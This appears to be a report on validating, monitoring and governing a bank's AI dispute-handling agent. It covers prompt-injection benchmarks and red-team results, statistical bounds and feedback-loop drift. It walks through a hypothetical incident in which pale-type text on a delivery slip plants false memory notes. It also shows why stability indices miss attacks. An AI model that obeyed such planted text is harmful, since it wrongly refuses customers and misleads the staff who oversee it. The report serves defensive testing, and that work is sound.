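A program inspects the simulated accounts after each run to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language model as grader because a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the grader too. They report three figures:

- how many tasks the agent completes with no attack
- how many it completes correctly under attack, without harmful side effects
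- how often the attacker's goal succeeds.

A bank needs all three, because an agent that cannot complete any task cannot carry out an attacker's task either. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later test that generates its attacks, left out AgentDojo's office setting because the agents it evaluated could not handle the long documents there and completed neither the users' tasks nor the attackers'. In the 2024 results, too, weaker models were often harder to attack, probably because they accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's remedy, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance.

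AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the whole goal. One goal was to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and then email the user's personal details to the attacker. No attack on GPT-4o achieved both, though the agent often did one of the two. A bank would want to count each harmful action separately.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) calls AgentDojo a standard framework in recent prompt-injection research. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a ready-made version, so banks can run it without building the settings themselves. But it simulates a customer's personal assistant with an honest user, so it doesn't test how a bank's agent handles a customer who lies when disputing a charge.

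Debenedetti and colleagues also report that a simple defence, in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads any outside text, cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The defence can't work if the tools needed for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases. That share would be much higher for the dispute agent, because the merchant's most valuable attack needs only the tool for closing disputes.

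*AgentDyn* (2026) covers some of what AgentDojo leaves out. Its tasks are longer and less predictable, and some instructions from outsiders are helpful. For example, a courier's website may tell the reader to enter a tracking number to see the signature, and an agent handling a dispute would never find the signature if it ignored every outside instruction. Nearly all the defences that did almost perfectly on earlier tests struggled on this one. A bank that buys a defence because of its AgentDojo score may get one that blocks attacks by preventing the agent from finishing its work.

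The tests in *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) come closest to a bank's own processes. They use 31 scenarios built from real regulatory cases, including lending, insurance, payments and money-laundering checks. Each scenario has permission checks, an audit log and a database the agent can change. The 856 attacks apply eight techniques to each of 107 weak points, and 107 harmless requests measure false alarms. Financial compliance professionals helped design the attacks.

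The share of attacks that worked ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher rate than Haiku, at 7.4%, but at least one technique succeeded against 21% of weak points with Sonnet, compared with 26% with Haiku. Both models are now old, but this reversal would matter to any bank choosing between two agents. The share of weak points where at least one technique succeeds is the better figure for comparing agents, because an attacker needs only one that works.

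Half of Yang and colleagues' attacks are jailbreaks, and others impersonate someone in authority or appeal to the agent's emotions. These attacks suit a dishonest customer better than a merchant who can only submit a document. *StepGuard* (2026), which proposes a safeguard that checks each step an agent takes, covers this variety by using AgentDojo and AgentDyn to test for planted text and AgentHarm to test for users who openly ask an agent to help with fraud or other crimes. A bank could combine tests in the same way and add a few hundred cases built from its own disputes, which no public test will contain.

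### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed how much the choice of attacks affects a result. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings, even though they had been developed only on office tasks.

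Scorecard validation also uses held-back data, because testing a model on its development sample would overstate its performance. Here, the held-back tasks prevented the attackers from getting credit for a text that worked on only one task.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeating attacks. It chose five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. The average was only 80%, so some attacks must fail nearly every time while others work almost at once. A tester therefore learns much less from running the same attack again than from running a new one.

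The 57% average also combined goals of very different seriousness. Attacks often succeeded in running a malicious program. They succeeded less often in stealing large amounts of data, which would do far more harm than a stray email. CAISI recommends looking at each goal individually. The dispute bank could report separate rates for false credits, wrong refusals and leaked transactions, and set a different limit for each.

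CAISI's later work uses attacks from participants in public competitions instead of fixed lists. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in the Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. A bank with a limited budget should therefore collect attacks that have beaten more resistant models.

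A firm testing an agent can't collect all of the contest's attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published part of the data and gave the full set to the American and British government institutes. Each developer received the attacks on its own models. Developers can train on these attacks, so a low success rate later may reflect training on those specific texts as well as broader resistance.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a paper on another public contest, shows how much the selection of attacks can affect the success rate. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then used the contest data to build a reusable test, on which attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against every agent they tried. Neither figure is the probability that a merchant's next delivery slip will fool a bank's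 agent.

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than the attacks in fixed test sets. Fixed sets are still useful for comparing two versions of the same agent, because both versions face the same attacks. To decide whether to launch, the bank also needs people who keep trying new attacks on its own agent, with its tools and defences in place. It can report their result in terms of effort, for instance "four testers found no way to obtain a false credit in 200 hours", which reflects what the bank knows more accurately than a percentage would.

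### What a clean result proves

Now suppose the testers run a fixed set of attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If no attack succeeds in AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, the result rules out only attack success rates above about 2%. A bank that wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests with no successful attacks, or more tests if a few attacks succeed.

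| Successful attacks in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Tests needed to claim less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |

The tests also have to be independent. A team could reach 3,000 by running 100 attack texts 30 times each, but if the text largely determines the result, it has learned little more than 100 tests would show. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective number of tests as

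*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per text and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 runs per text and *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 194, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. The awkward part is that testers who see no successes have no data from which to estimate *ρ*. The cautious choice is to count distinct texts and use an upper bound of 3%.

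A figure of 0.1% is even harder to support when an attack only makes a wrong decision more likely. The agent sometimes wrongly sides with merchants even without an attack, so testers have to compare paired runs, one with the attack and one without. If 4% of pairs disagree by chance, they need about 150,000 pairs to bring the margin of error down to 0.1 percentage points. Banks are unlikely to test that many delivery slips before launch, so for this attack they will have to rely on the limit on how many claims a merchant can defeat before a clerk steps in.

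Even when the tests are independent and the number of successful attacks is clearly zero, the most serious limitation is that the 3/*n* bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the ones tested. A scorecard's hold-out sample roughly meets this condition because the developers choose it at random from past applicants, and next year's applicants will resemble them unless the economy or the bank's marketing changes. Applicants also don't study the scorecard's errors and then all apply with the characteristics it misjudges.

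Attackers do something close to that when they reuse a text that works. If a test runs 3,000 of last year's attacks and none succeeds, it can support the claim that similar attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time. It can't limit the success rate of an attack left out of the test, however many attacks it includes. For example, a narrow statistical interval around CAISI's first result of 11% would have excluded the 81% it found next.

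For ordinary disputes, unlike attacks, the bank can reasonably estimate how the agent will perform next quarter from a random sample of last quarter's cases, with the usual confidence intervals. Validators should report results for disputes and attacks separately, and note next to each attack success rate where the attacks came from and how many different ones the testers tried.

### Running the feedback loops in advance

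AgentDojo doesn't cover an agent that handles one task after another without a reset. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could take effect only when a later task supplies the tools it needs. Testing each case separately will also miss slow drift caused by notes and ratings.

To test for drift, the bank can run many simulated months with memory and tuning switched on and compare the results with a run in which both are off. The Coinbase team's replay, with and without free-text notes, made this kind of comparison for memory alone. The difference between the runs shows how far the agent has drifted, but to tell whether the drift will stop, the bank also needs *g*, the fraction of a deviation that each cycle passes on to the next.

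Estimating *g* from natural drift is difficult because the early changes are small. It is easier to push the agent on purpose and see how long the push lasts. The testers need three runs on the same sequence of disputes:

1. Memory and tuning are off, and every dispute starts from the original agent.
2. Memory and tuning are on, as they would be in use.
3. Memory and tuning are on, but the agent starts with a version that the testers have made too generous by 10 percentage points.

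The gap between the first two runs is the drift. The gap between the second and third starts at 10 points and shrinks to 10 × *g*^*k* after *k* cycles.

| Cycles | Gap left if *g* = 0.5 | Gap left if *g* = 0.9 | Gap left if *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

If each cycle contains 10,000 disputes and the agent credits about half of them, chance can move the measured gap by about 1.4 points either way. This error is small enough to tell these three agents apart after five cycles. A measured gap of 5.9 points would put *g* between 0.85 and 0.94.

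The eventual drift is still hard to predict. With a constant push of 2 points per round, *d*/(1 − *g*) is 14 points at the lower value of *g* and 33 at the higher one. The bank would not know how large the drift would become, but it would know that the loop is dangerous, which is enough to justify changing how it tunes the agent before launch.

Testers should run a smaller version of the same experiment on the agent's memory. They plant one false note about a merchant, run the merchant's next 50 disputes, and count the wrong decisions and the new notes that repeat the claim. If each false note leads on average to more than one new false note, the error will spread until something removes it, but it should die out if the average is well below one and the platform lets old notes expire.

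The simulated customers are the weakest part of any such simulation, because someone has to decide how they rate a refusal, and the estimate of *g* depends directly on that choice. The bank can check the simulated ratings against real ratings of past letters, although customers may react differently to an agent's letters than to a clerk's. Running the simulation with both mild and harsh raters would show how much the estimate depends on them. The simulation also requires five actual rounds of tuning for each run that has tuning on, so a bank would use it for an agent with a rating loop and not for a chatbot that keeps no memory.

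### Validating the grader

Programs can check credits and dispute status, but they cannot judge whether a letter explains a refusal clearly and accurately. People can, but having them read tens of thousands of simulated letters would cost too much, so testers often use another language model as the grader. Greenberg Traurig lists this method, "LLM-as-a-judge testing", among the forms of assurance in the OCC's framework.

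A grader fits the old procedure for validating models better than the agent does. It turns an input into a score, and people can supply the right answers for a sample, so ordinary outcomes analysis is possible. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect automated scores to contain errors, so they consider it necessary for people to evaluate a sample so that the bank knows how large those errors are.

The errors can be large, as they were for the model judges in the essay experiment and in Park and Choi's pilot. The planted line in the merchant's slip can also mislead a grader that reads it. The bank can avoid that by giving the grader the courier's record and the agent's letter, but not the slip.

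Breeden also considers the concern that a grader may share the biases of the model it grades. He thinks this happens mostly because people ask vague questions, such as whether a message is "ethical". He proposes that staff list assertions that should be true of any compliant message, and that the grader check each message against each one. For the dispute agent, one assertion might be "The letter tells the customer how to appeal." This should make errors easier to find, since a person can check each assertion separately. It would help less with an assertion such as "The evidence supports the decision", where the grader has to make the same judgement as the agent and may make the same mistake.

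Once people have labelled a sample, the bank can correct the grader's count. Let *s* be the share of bad letters that the grader flags, *f* the share of good letters it flags by mistake, and *q* the share it flags overall. The true share of bad letters is then

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a grader catches 80% of bad letters, wrongly flags 5% of good ones and flags 8% of all letters, only 4% of the letters are bad. If the bank reported the 8% without correcting for the grader's errors, it would report twice the real rate. When bad letters are very rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and people have to read the flagged letters to find the real failures.

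If the grader catches only 80% of successful attacks, the bank would need 3,750 clean tests, rather than 3,000, to claim that fewer than 0.1% of attacks succeed. The 80% is itself an estimate, and if it comes from the grader catching 40 of 50 known failures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At 67%, the bank would need nearly 4,500 clean tests. The 50 known failures should include successful attacks, because a grader that is good at spotting rude letters may miss a polite one that repeats a merchant's lie.

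## Monitoring, changes and incidents

Tests before launch cover one version of an agent, a sample of past disputes and the attacks testers thought to try. All three go out of date once customers start using the agent. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC tie monitoring to changes in a bank's products, activities, clients, data and markets. A bank can apply scorecard teams' standard measure of changes in clients to an agent, but it is nearly useless for detecting attacks.

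### The population stability index

While a lender waits for outcomes, it can check whether this month's applicants still resemble the people in the development sample. Staff sort applicants into groups, such as income bands, and compare each group's current share with its share in that sample. The population stability index (PSI) combines the differences into one number:

PSI = sum over all groups of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

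Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so any group that grows or shrinks adds to the index. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything above 0.25 means a substantial change.

The card-dispute bank could group disputes by type. Suppose an airline goes bankrupt and many customers dispute the price of their tickets.

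| Type of dispute | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcel | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| Cancelled booking | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| Other | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374 |

The index exceeds the lower alarm level, so someone should check how well the agent handles cancelled bookings. If validators found before launch that it handles them worse than missing parcels, the bank can expect more errors this month even though the agent hasn't changed. The index works equally well for changes in customers' languages or in the size of the disputed charges.

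The alarm levels are rules of thumb. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that these levels ignore the number of cases and groups. With 100 disputes in ten equal groups, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time, while with 10,000 disputes it would rarely exceed 0.002. The index is also infinite if a group was empty in one of the two periods, as when the bank accepts a new type of dispute. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) calls the index the most widely used measure of its kind, but recommends the related Jensen-Shannon divergence for data with empty groups.

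A high value doesn't show what caused the change. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender runs a credit check on everyone for marketing purposes. Every applicant then has one more enquiry on file and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

### Why the index misses attacks

Now sort the 10,000 monthly disputes into those with a hostile document and those without. If hostile documents rise from 0.01% of traffic to 0.11%, or from one a month to 11, the index is

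(0.0011 − 0.0001) × ln(0.0011/0.0001) + (0.9989 − 0.9999) × ln(0.9989/0.9999) ≈ 0.002

This elevenfold rise in attacks produces an index value of about a fortieth of the lower alarm threshold, 0.1. Hostile documents would have to make up about 1.9% of traffic, or 190 a month, to reach that threshold.

The index behaves this way because it multiplies each group's relative change by the share of the population that moved. That suits a lender, since 11 unusual applicants among 10,000 barely affect a loan portfolio. But one of 11 hostile slips could contain an attack that works every time.

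A lower alarm level would solve only part of the problem. A rise from one to 11 is far too large to be chance, and another measure that du Pisanie and colleagues review would show it clearly. That measure is the largest relative change in any group, which is 10 for the hostile documents and only 0.75 for the cancelled bookings. However, both measures require staff to know which documents are hostile, and a bank that could identify them reliably would block them instead of counting them. If staff group documents by length or language, the hostile documents fall into the same groups as ordinary ones, and neither measure changes noticeably.

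Scorecards have a milder version of this problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that stability measures cannot detect changes outside the scorecard. For example, a new salesperson may change how many people accept a bank's telephone offer, even though the people called look the same as last year's.

### Watching what the agent does

An agent under an attacker's influence can look healthy to the staff who run its servers because it answers quickly and produces no error messages. Under the OCC's framework, as National Law Review describes it, a system can work normally in the technical sense while taking harmful actions. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes a commentator, Meghji, who contrasts a trading algorithm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes with "the quiet disaster" of a model that drifts for months. He says the drift goes unnoticed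 because monitoring fails, and a switch for turning the agent off would not fix that.

The bank therefore has to monitor the agent's actions. Crowell & Moring suggest comparing the agent's logs with its permissions, but this misses an attack that stays within those permissions. Comparing the logs with the agent's usual pattern of actions finds more. The dispute agent normally opens the courier's record before it closes a dispute, so a run that skips this step deserves attention even though the permissions allow it.

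Patterns across runs matter too. If merchants win 30% of disputes on average, the chance that a typical merchant wins 12 in a row is 0.3^12, or about one in two million. Four wins in a row are weak evidence of cheating, because if 3,000 merchants each had four disputes, about 24 of them would win all four by luck. A small merchant can therefore cheat several customers before its record looks unusual. A merchant who ships carefully also wins most disputes, so a winning streak is a reason to read the files but not proof of cheating.

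Blocked actions are rarer and easier to interpret. When the permissions stop a request for a $600 credit, the bank loses nothing and learns that something led the agent to try. The cause may be a confusing instruction rather than an attack, but legitimate work seldom produces such requests, so staff can read every one. They should also investigate if the number of blocked actions suddenly falls to zero, because the log may have stopped recording.

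The bank can also submit invented disputes with known answers to the live platform, some of them with hostile slips. Suppose a change makes the agent obey 5% of planted attacks that it used to resist. If the bank plants 20 different attacks a day and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of seeing at least one succeed is 64% within a day and 95% within three days. The platform must keep the resulting credits out of real accounts and the notes out of memory, without giving the model any hint that the case is a test. These cases reveal changes in the agent, including unannounced ones, but are much less useful for finding attacks that the bank hasn't thought of.

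For those, staff have to read trajectories. Reading a random sample of 200 a month takes about 30 hours at nine minutes each and gives a fair estimate of the agent's ordinary error rate. But random sampling is a poor way to find attacks. If 11 of the month's 10,000 disputes contain hostile slips, the sample has only a 20% chance of including one. Staff should therefore read a random sample to measure errors and, separately, the runs that the other checks flag.

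### Watching the feedback loops

An agent can drift even when every run looks reasonable, because its earlier outputs shape its later inputs. One warning sign is the share of retrieved text that the agent wrote itself:

words retrieved from the agent's own notes / all words retrieved

If the agent reads 200 words from a courier's record, 300 from a slip and 500 from its own notes, the share from its own notes is 50%. The platform can calculate this automatically if every note is labelled with its source. A rising share is not necessarily harmful, since correct notes accumulate too, but it is more worrying if many notes have one origin. Fourteen notes that call a merchant reliable are weaker evidence than they appear if 13 of them followed from the first.

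For a more direct check, the bank can handle a random holdout group of disputes with memory switched off and the version of the model from before any tuning on ratings. If the credit rate for the other disputes diverges from the holdout group's, memory or tuning is the likely cause, because a change in customers or merchants would affect both groups.

The size of the holdout determines how soon the bank notices the excess credits. In the earlier example with *g* = 0.9, excess credits grow from 2.0 points after one round of tuning to 3.8, 5.4 and 6.9 after the next three. Suppose the bank tunes once a quarter, handles 30,000 disputes each quarter and credits about half of them.

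| Share of disputes in the holdout | Disputes per quarter | 95% margin of error, in points | Excess first exceeds the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5.7 | After four rounds |
| 5% | 1,500 | 2.6 | After two rounds |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1.9 | After one round |
| 20% | 6,000 | 1.4 | After one round |

A 5% holdout seems a reasonable compromise. The bank would probably notice the drift within six months, when it costs about $68,000 a month, rather than after a year, when it costs about $124,000 a month.

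The comparison shows that decisions differ between the groups, but not which group's decisions are right. The agent may have learned something true about merchants, in which case the holdout customers are getting worse decisions. Staff have to check a sample from both groups against evidence from outside the agent, such as courier records. If the holdout does worse, the bank has to decide how many customers it will treat less well to keep the comparison.

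A holdout also misses feedback loops that run through other systems, such as the card-fraud model. The holdout agent reads the same fraud scores as the main agent, so both groups drift together. To isolate that loop, the bank would also need to keep an old version of the fraud model and use its scores in the holdout.

### What changes when the model changes

Drift is gradual, but a vendor can change an agent's behaviour overnight. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose supplier upgrades the language model it uses to read news. The fund's returns change, but no alert goes off because each component still works. Published results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this scenario is realistic. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed the company's standard tests, and by Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7.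 In the Coinbase replay, free-text memory raised the share of blocked payments far more with GPT-5.4 than with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a bank that switches models can strengthen or weaken a feedback loop even if it leaves the memory unchanged.

These results come from public tests or other firms' products, and the Coinbase comparison uses two companies' models rather than two versions of the same model. A bank has to measure the effect on its own disputes. It can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored cases and count the decisions that differ. It should also run the old version twice to see how many decisions differ by chance.

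The overall error rate is not enough to assess a new version, because it can stay the same while individual decisions change. Suppose 30 decisions differ between two runs of the old version, but 80 differ between old and new. If 40 of the 80 go from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the error rate is unchanged, yet all 40 new errors could be refusals of cancelled bookings. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn of the same problem in scorecards, where two shifts in the applicants can offset each other and leave the average predicted default rate unchanged.

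### Which changes need which tests

SR 26-2 ties the timing of validation partly to changes in the model, but an agent needs more specific rules because staff may edit its instructions every week. The bank can respond in three ways.

A quick retest runs a stored set of ordinary disputes, known attacks and forbidden requests, and takes perhaps a few hours. Full validation adds a fresh review of which text can influence which actions, new attacks by human testers, and a simulation of any feedback loops. A new ranking is a check of whether the agent still belongs in its risk tier. One workable division for the dispute agent follows.

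| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reword an instruction but keep its meaning | Quick retest | Wording alone can alter decisions |
| Staff change what counts as a valid dispute | Full validation | Some stored answers are no longer correct |
| Vendor makes a small update to the model | Quick retest, then full validation if results move too far | Most updates will matter little, but the bank cannot see which |
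| Vendor replaces the model, or the bank tunes it | Full validation | Old results describe a different model |
| Agent gains a tool that reads merchants' websites | Full validation, and a new ranking if it exposes more sensitive data | Strangers gain a new way to send it text |
| Agent gains a tool that acts, or its credit limit rises | New ranking, then full validation | The worst possible outcome is now worse |
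| Memory grows | Quick retest every month with the current memory loaded | Nobody makes a decision that would trigger a test |
| Bank cuts the number of clerks who check decisions | New ranking | Human review may have become a formality |

In a full validation after the model is tuned, validators can reuse their earlier review of the paths from text to actions, because tuning does not change those paths. A new tool or text source adds paths to review. Validators have already reviewed the dispute agent's 20 pairs of text source and action. Adding a tool that emails merchants would create five more pairs, and adding merchants' websites as a source instead would create four.

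Mayer Brown advises firms to put any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy through change control, which means reviewing and approving the change before it takes effect. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank may also restate the agent's purpose after a material change. This helps staff notice scope drift, in which an agent gradually takes on work that nobody approved.

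Small edits can add up in the same way. If two versions of the agent decide 50 of 1,000 test disputes differently, a quick retest has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Ten edits that each make the agent one point more generous could therefore each pass a comparison with the previous version, even though they add up to 10 points. Staff should compare every new version with the last fully validated one.

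Bank technology staff already know how to introduce a change safely. In a December 2024 report covered by ABA Banking Journal's *OCC* (2024), the OCC called it critical that banks and their suppliers test software updates before using them, roll them out in phases and keep backups that nobody can alter. For the dispute agent, a phased rollout could mean sending 5% of disputes to the new version for a week. The bank also needs to be able to return to the old version, but a vendor that hosts the model may have withdrawn it. Contracts can require vendors to announce such changes, but planted test cases give the bank its own evidence of changes the vendor doesn't announce.

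### An incident at the dispute agent

Suppose that on 2 March the boots merchant sends another delivery slip with text in pale type, claiming that the bank has verified his slips and that a rival shop often fails to deliver. The agent decides the dispute correctly but saves both claims as notes. Over the next seven weeks it retrieves them in 23 disputes. It closes all 12 that involve the boots merchant in his favour and credits all 11 customers who complain about the rival.

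On 20 April, the boots merchant's twelfth win sets off an alarm. An analyst reads the trajectories, sees that the agent skipped the courier's record in nine of them, and finds the note about verified slips. If staff had read only a random 2% of trajectories, they would have had a 37% chance of seeing at least one of the 23 runs, and would still have had to recognise what was wrong.

The bank suspends the agent completely because nobody knows yet whether other merchants have done the same. Clerks take over about 500 disputes a day. Ten clerks can handle that many, but with two the backlog would grow by 400 a day. Greenberg Traurig advise banks to plan for incorrect operation as well as outages, which here means keeping enough trained clerks to take over when the agent is running but can't be trusted.

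Suspending an agent stops new runs but may not stop current ones, so staff also revoke the agent's permissions by cancelling the keys it uses to reach accounts, files and memory. A run already in progress will then fail if it tries to issue a credit.

Before anyone repairs the agent's memory, staff copy the slips, the extracted text, the retrieved notes, the tool calls and the version numbers to storage that the agent and its usual administrators cannot alter. If they deleted the false notes first, they could not trace the notes back to the slip of 2 March.

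They then work out how far the false claims spread. One rule is to treat a note as contaminated if the agent wrote it during a run that had retrieved another contaminated note, and to repeat this until no more turn up. This is safer than searching for the merchant's words, which is unreliable because the agent writes notes in its own words. If the agent saved one note in each of the 23 runs, the rule finds those 23 and the original two. Some of the 25 may be harmless, but dropping them does little harm.

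The bank restores the memory to its state on 1 March. This also removes about 16,000 notes from other disputes, which staff can add back because none of them came from a contaminated run. This is safe only if nobody else planted anything during those weeks. A more cautious bank would add back only fixed facts, such as outcomes and dates, or restart without the notes and leave them out until it had searched them for other attacks.

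Staff also correct any errors that have spread from the agent's memory to other systems. They check each place the inventory entry lists as receiving the agent's outputs. They remove the 12 rejected claims from the fraud model's training data and retrain the model if it has already used them. If the bank used ratings to tune the agent's language model in early April, staff go back to the previous version and repeat the tuning without the 23 disputes. If the bank keeps only 30 days of memory backups, every copy it has on 20 April also contains the false notes.

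The bank then turns to the customers. Legal 500 reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent check that the remediation is complete. The bank cannot wait for complaints, because most of the refused customers believe the merchant proved delivery. Clerks decide all 23 disputes again using courier records. They find that eight of the 12 refusals were wrong and pay those customers $180 each, or $1,440 in total, plus any fees or interest the refusal caused. Three of the 11 credits were also wrong. The bank can reverse them, with whatever notice the law requires, or absorb the $540 because those customers had no part in the attack. If the bank took money from the rival shop to fund those three credits, it must also repay the shop.

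Staff then add the slip and several reworded versions to the stored tests. They also test whether a document from one merchant can create a note about another, which is the weakness that let the attack spread. Fixing it requires changing the permissions, so the bank treats the repair as a change and tests it in full. The bank then returns the agent to a small share of disputes, with clerks approving each decision at first.

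The sums in this incident are small because the merchant is small, but the same two sentences about a large retailer could have affected thousands of customers in the same seven weeks. A bank can find out in advance how long each step would take. National Law Review recommends adding AI scenarios to the tabletop exercises in which staff rehearse their response to an incident. A useful exercise would be to restore a test copy's memory and check whether any trace of a planted note survives.

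### The privacy cost of full logs

The investigation worked only because the bank still had the complete record of a run from 49 days earlier. If it had kept records for only 30 days, staff would have found the false notes but not the slip that caused them.

A bank that keeps all of its agent's logs accumulates sensitive information. Customers explain their purchases when they dispute them, so the logs may reveal an illness, a divorce or a hidden debt, alongside card transactions and home addresses. A thief who gained access to the logs might learn more than the agent could have disclosed in one conversation. Greenberg Traurig lists sensitive information in prompts and logs among the risks that the OCC's framework singles out.

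The bank can reduce the amount of data it stores, including customer data, by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. It could keep each run's tool calls, decision, version numbers and links between notes and their sources for years, because these take little space and contain less about the customer. It could delete the full text after, say, six months, unless an investigation or legal dispute requires it for longer. It can also replace card numbers with codes from the start, and could hide customers' names from staff who read sampled trajectories, since they rarely need them.

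Automatic redaction of the text itself is riskier. A program that removes everything except the facts of the dispute might also remove the line in pale type, which is evidence of an attack. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document, would let the bank confirm later that a slip someone produces is identical to the one the agent read, but the bank could not use it to recover the text if every copy had been deleted. Keeping the full text for six months would have been more than enough for this incident, but too short if an attacker planted a note and waited a year before using it.

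## Who is responsible, inside the bank and outside it

An analyst found the false notes in the boots merchant's case, but several departments could have prevented them. Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence.

The first line is the business that uses the agent, here the card-disputes department. The department's head decides what the agent is for, monitors its daily work and answers for its mistakes. The second line consists of independent risk functions, such as model risk management and compliance, which set standards and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two follow the bank's policies.

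SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and OCC, excludes agents but describes how these roles fit together. It states that auditors should generally not repeat validation. An auditor reviewing the dispute agent might pick ten changes from the last quarter and check that each one had the retest the bank's rules call for, but she wouldn't write hostile delivery slips herself. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that risk managers worry the United States is substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. An auditor who helps design the agent's tests has the same problem on a smaller scale, because she later has to judge her own work.

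The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the validators sit in the organisation, but they warn about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. A bank could therefore borrow a tester from its security department, provided the tester had no part in building the agent.

### Challenging a security hole

Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, and all three are harder to find when the flaw is a security vulnerability. Suppose a tester discovers that text on a delivery slip can make the dispute agent save a false note. A reviewer trained on scorecards may never have written such an attack, and a security specialist who could write one might not know whether the customer's claim was valid, so the review needs both.

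Security staff are not independent either if they chose the agent's filters and permissions. For this purpose they count as its developers, so someone else should test the agent by attacking it.

When validators find that a scorecard understates risk, the developers recalibrate it. But nobody at the bank can repair a weakness in a vendor's language model, so the challenger needs the standing to remove a tool, lower a limit or suspend the agent. Each of these creates work for the disputes department, which will object. A bank might allow three months to fix a scorecard, but once a text has manipulated the agent, other merchants can copy it the same afternoon. It therefore makes sense to let the challenger suspend the agent before hearing objections.

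### Three places to put the work

Sharma, the Citigroup model-risk leader, wants to extend model risk management to agents, arguing that a bank that treats an agent only as software will underestimate biased output and unstable behaviour, and that abandoning the established framework would leave a regulatory vacuum. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* argues that model risk management and vendor risk management can remain effective if banks adapt them. Extending model risk management is also practical because model-risk departments already employ independent people who can delay a launch and who routinely compare decisions with outcomes.

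Others want governance designed for AI from the start. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that the usual risk rating, one-time validation and periodic monitoring are ineffective for generative AI. They propose four layers:

- controls beside each model that act within milliseconds
- controls for the whole firm that collect readings from the first layer and enforce policy
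- programs run by regulators that look for dangerous patterns across firms
- checks by independent auditors.

The Systemic Risk Centre essay goes too far in claiming that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to AI models at all, because validators can compare the dispute agent's decisions with courier records much as they compare a scorecard with defaults. Kurshan and colleagues also call complex AI systems impossible to govern by traditional model risk management, but a $500 limit in the agent's permissions works however complex the language model is. They are more persuasive about speed, since a quarterly review cannot stop an attack that spreads in a day.

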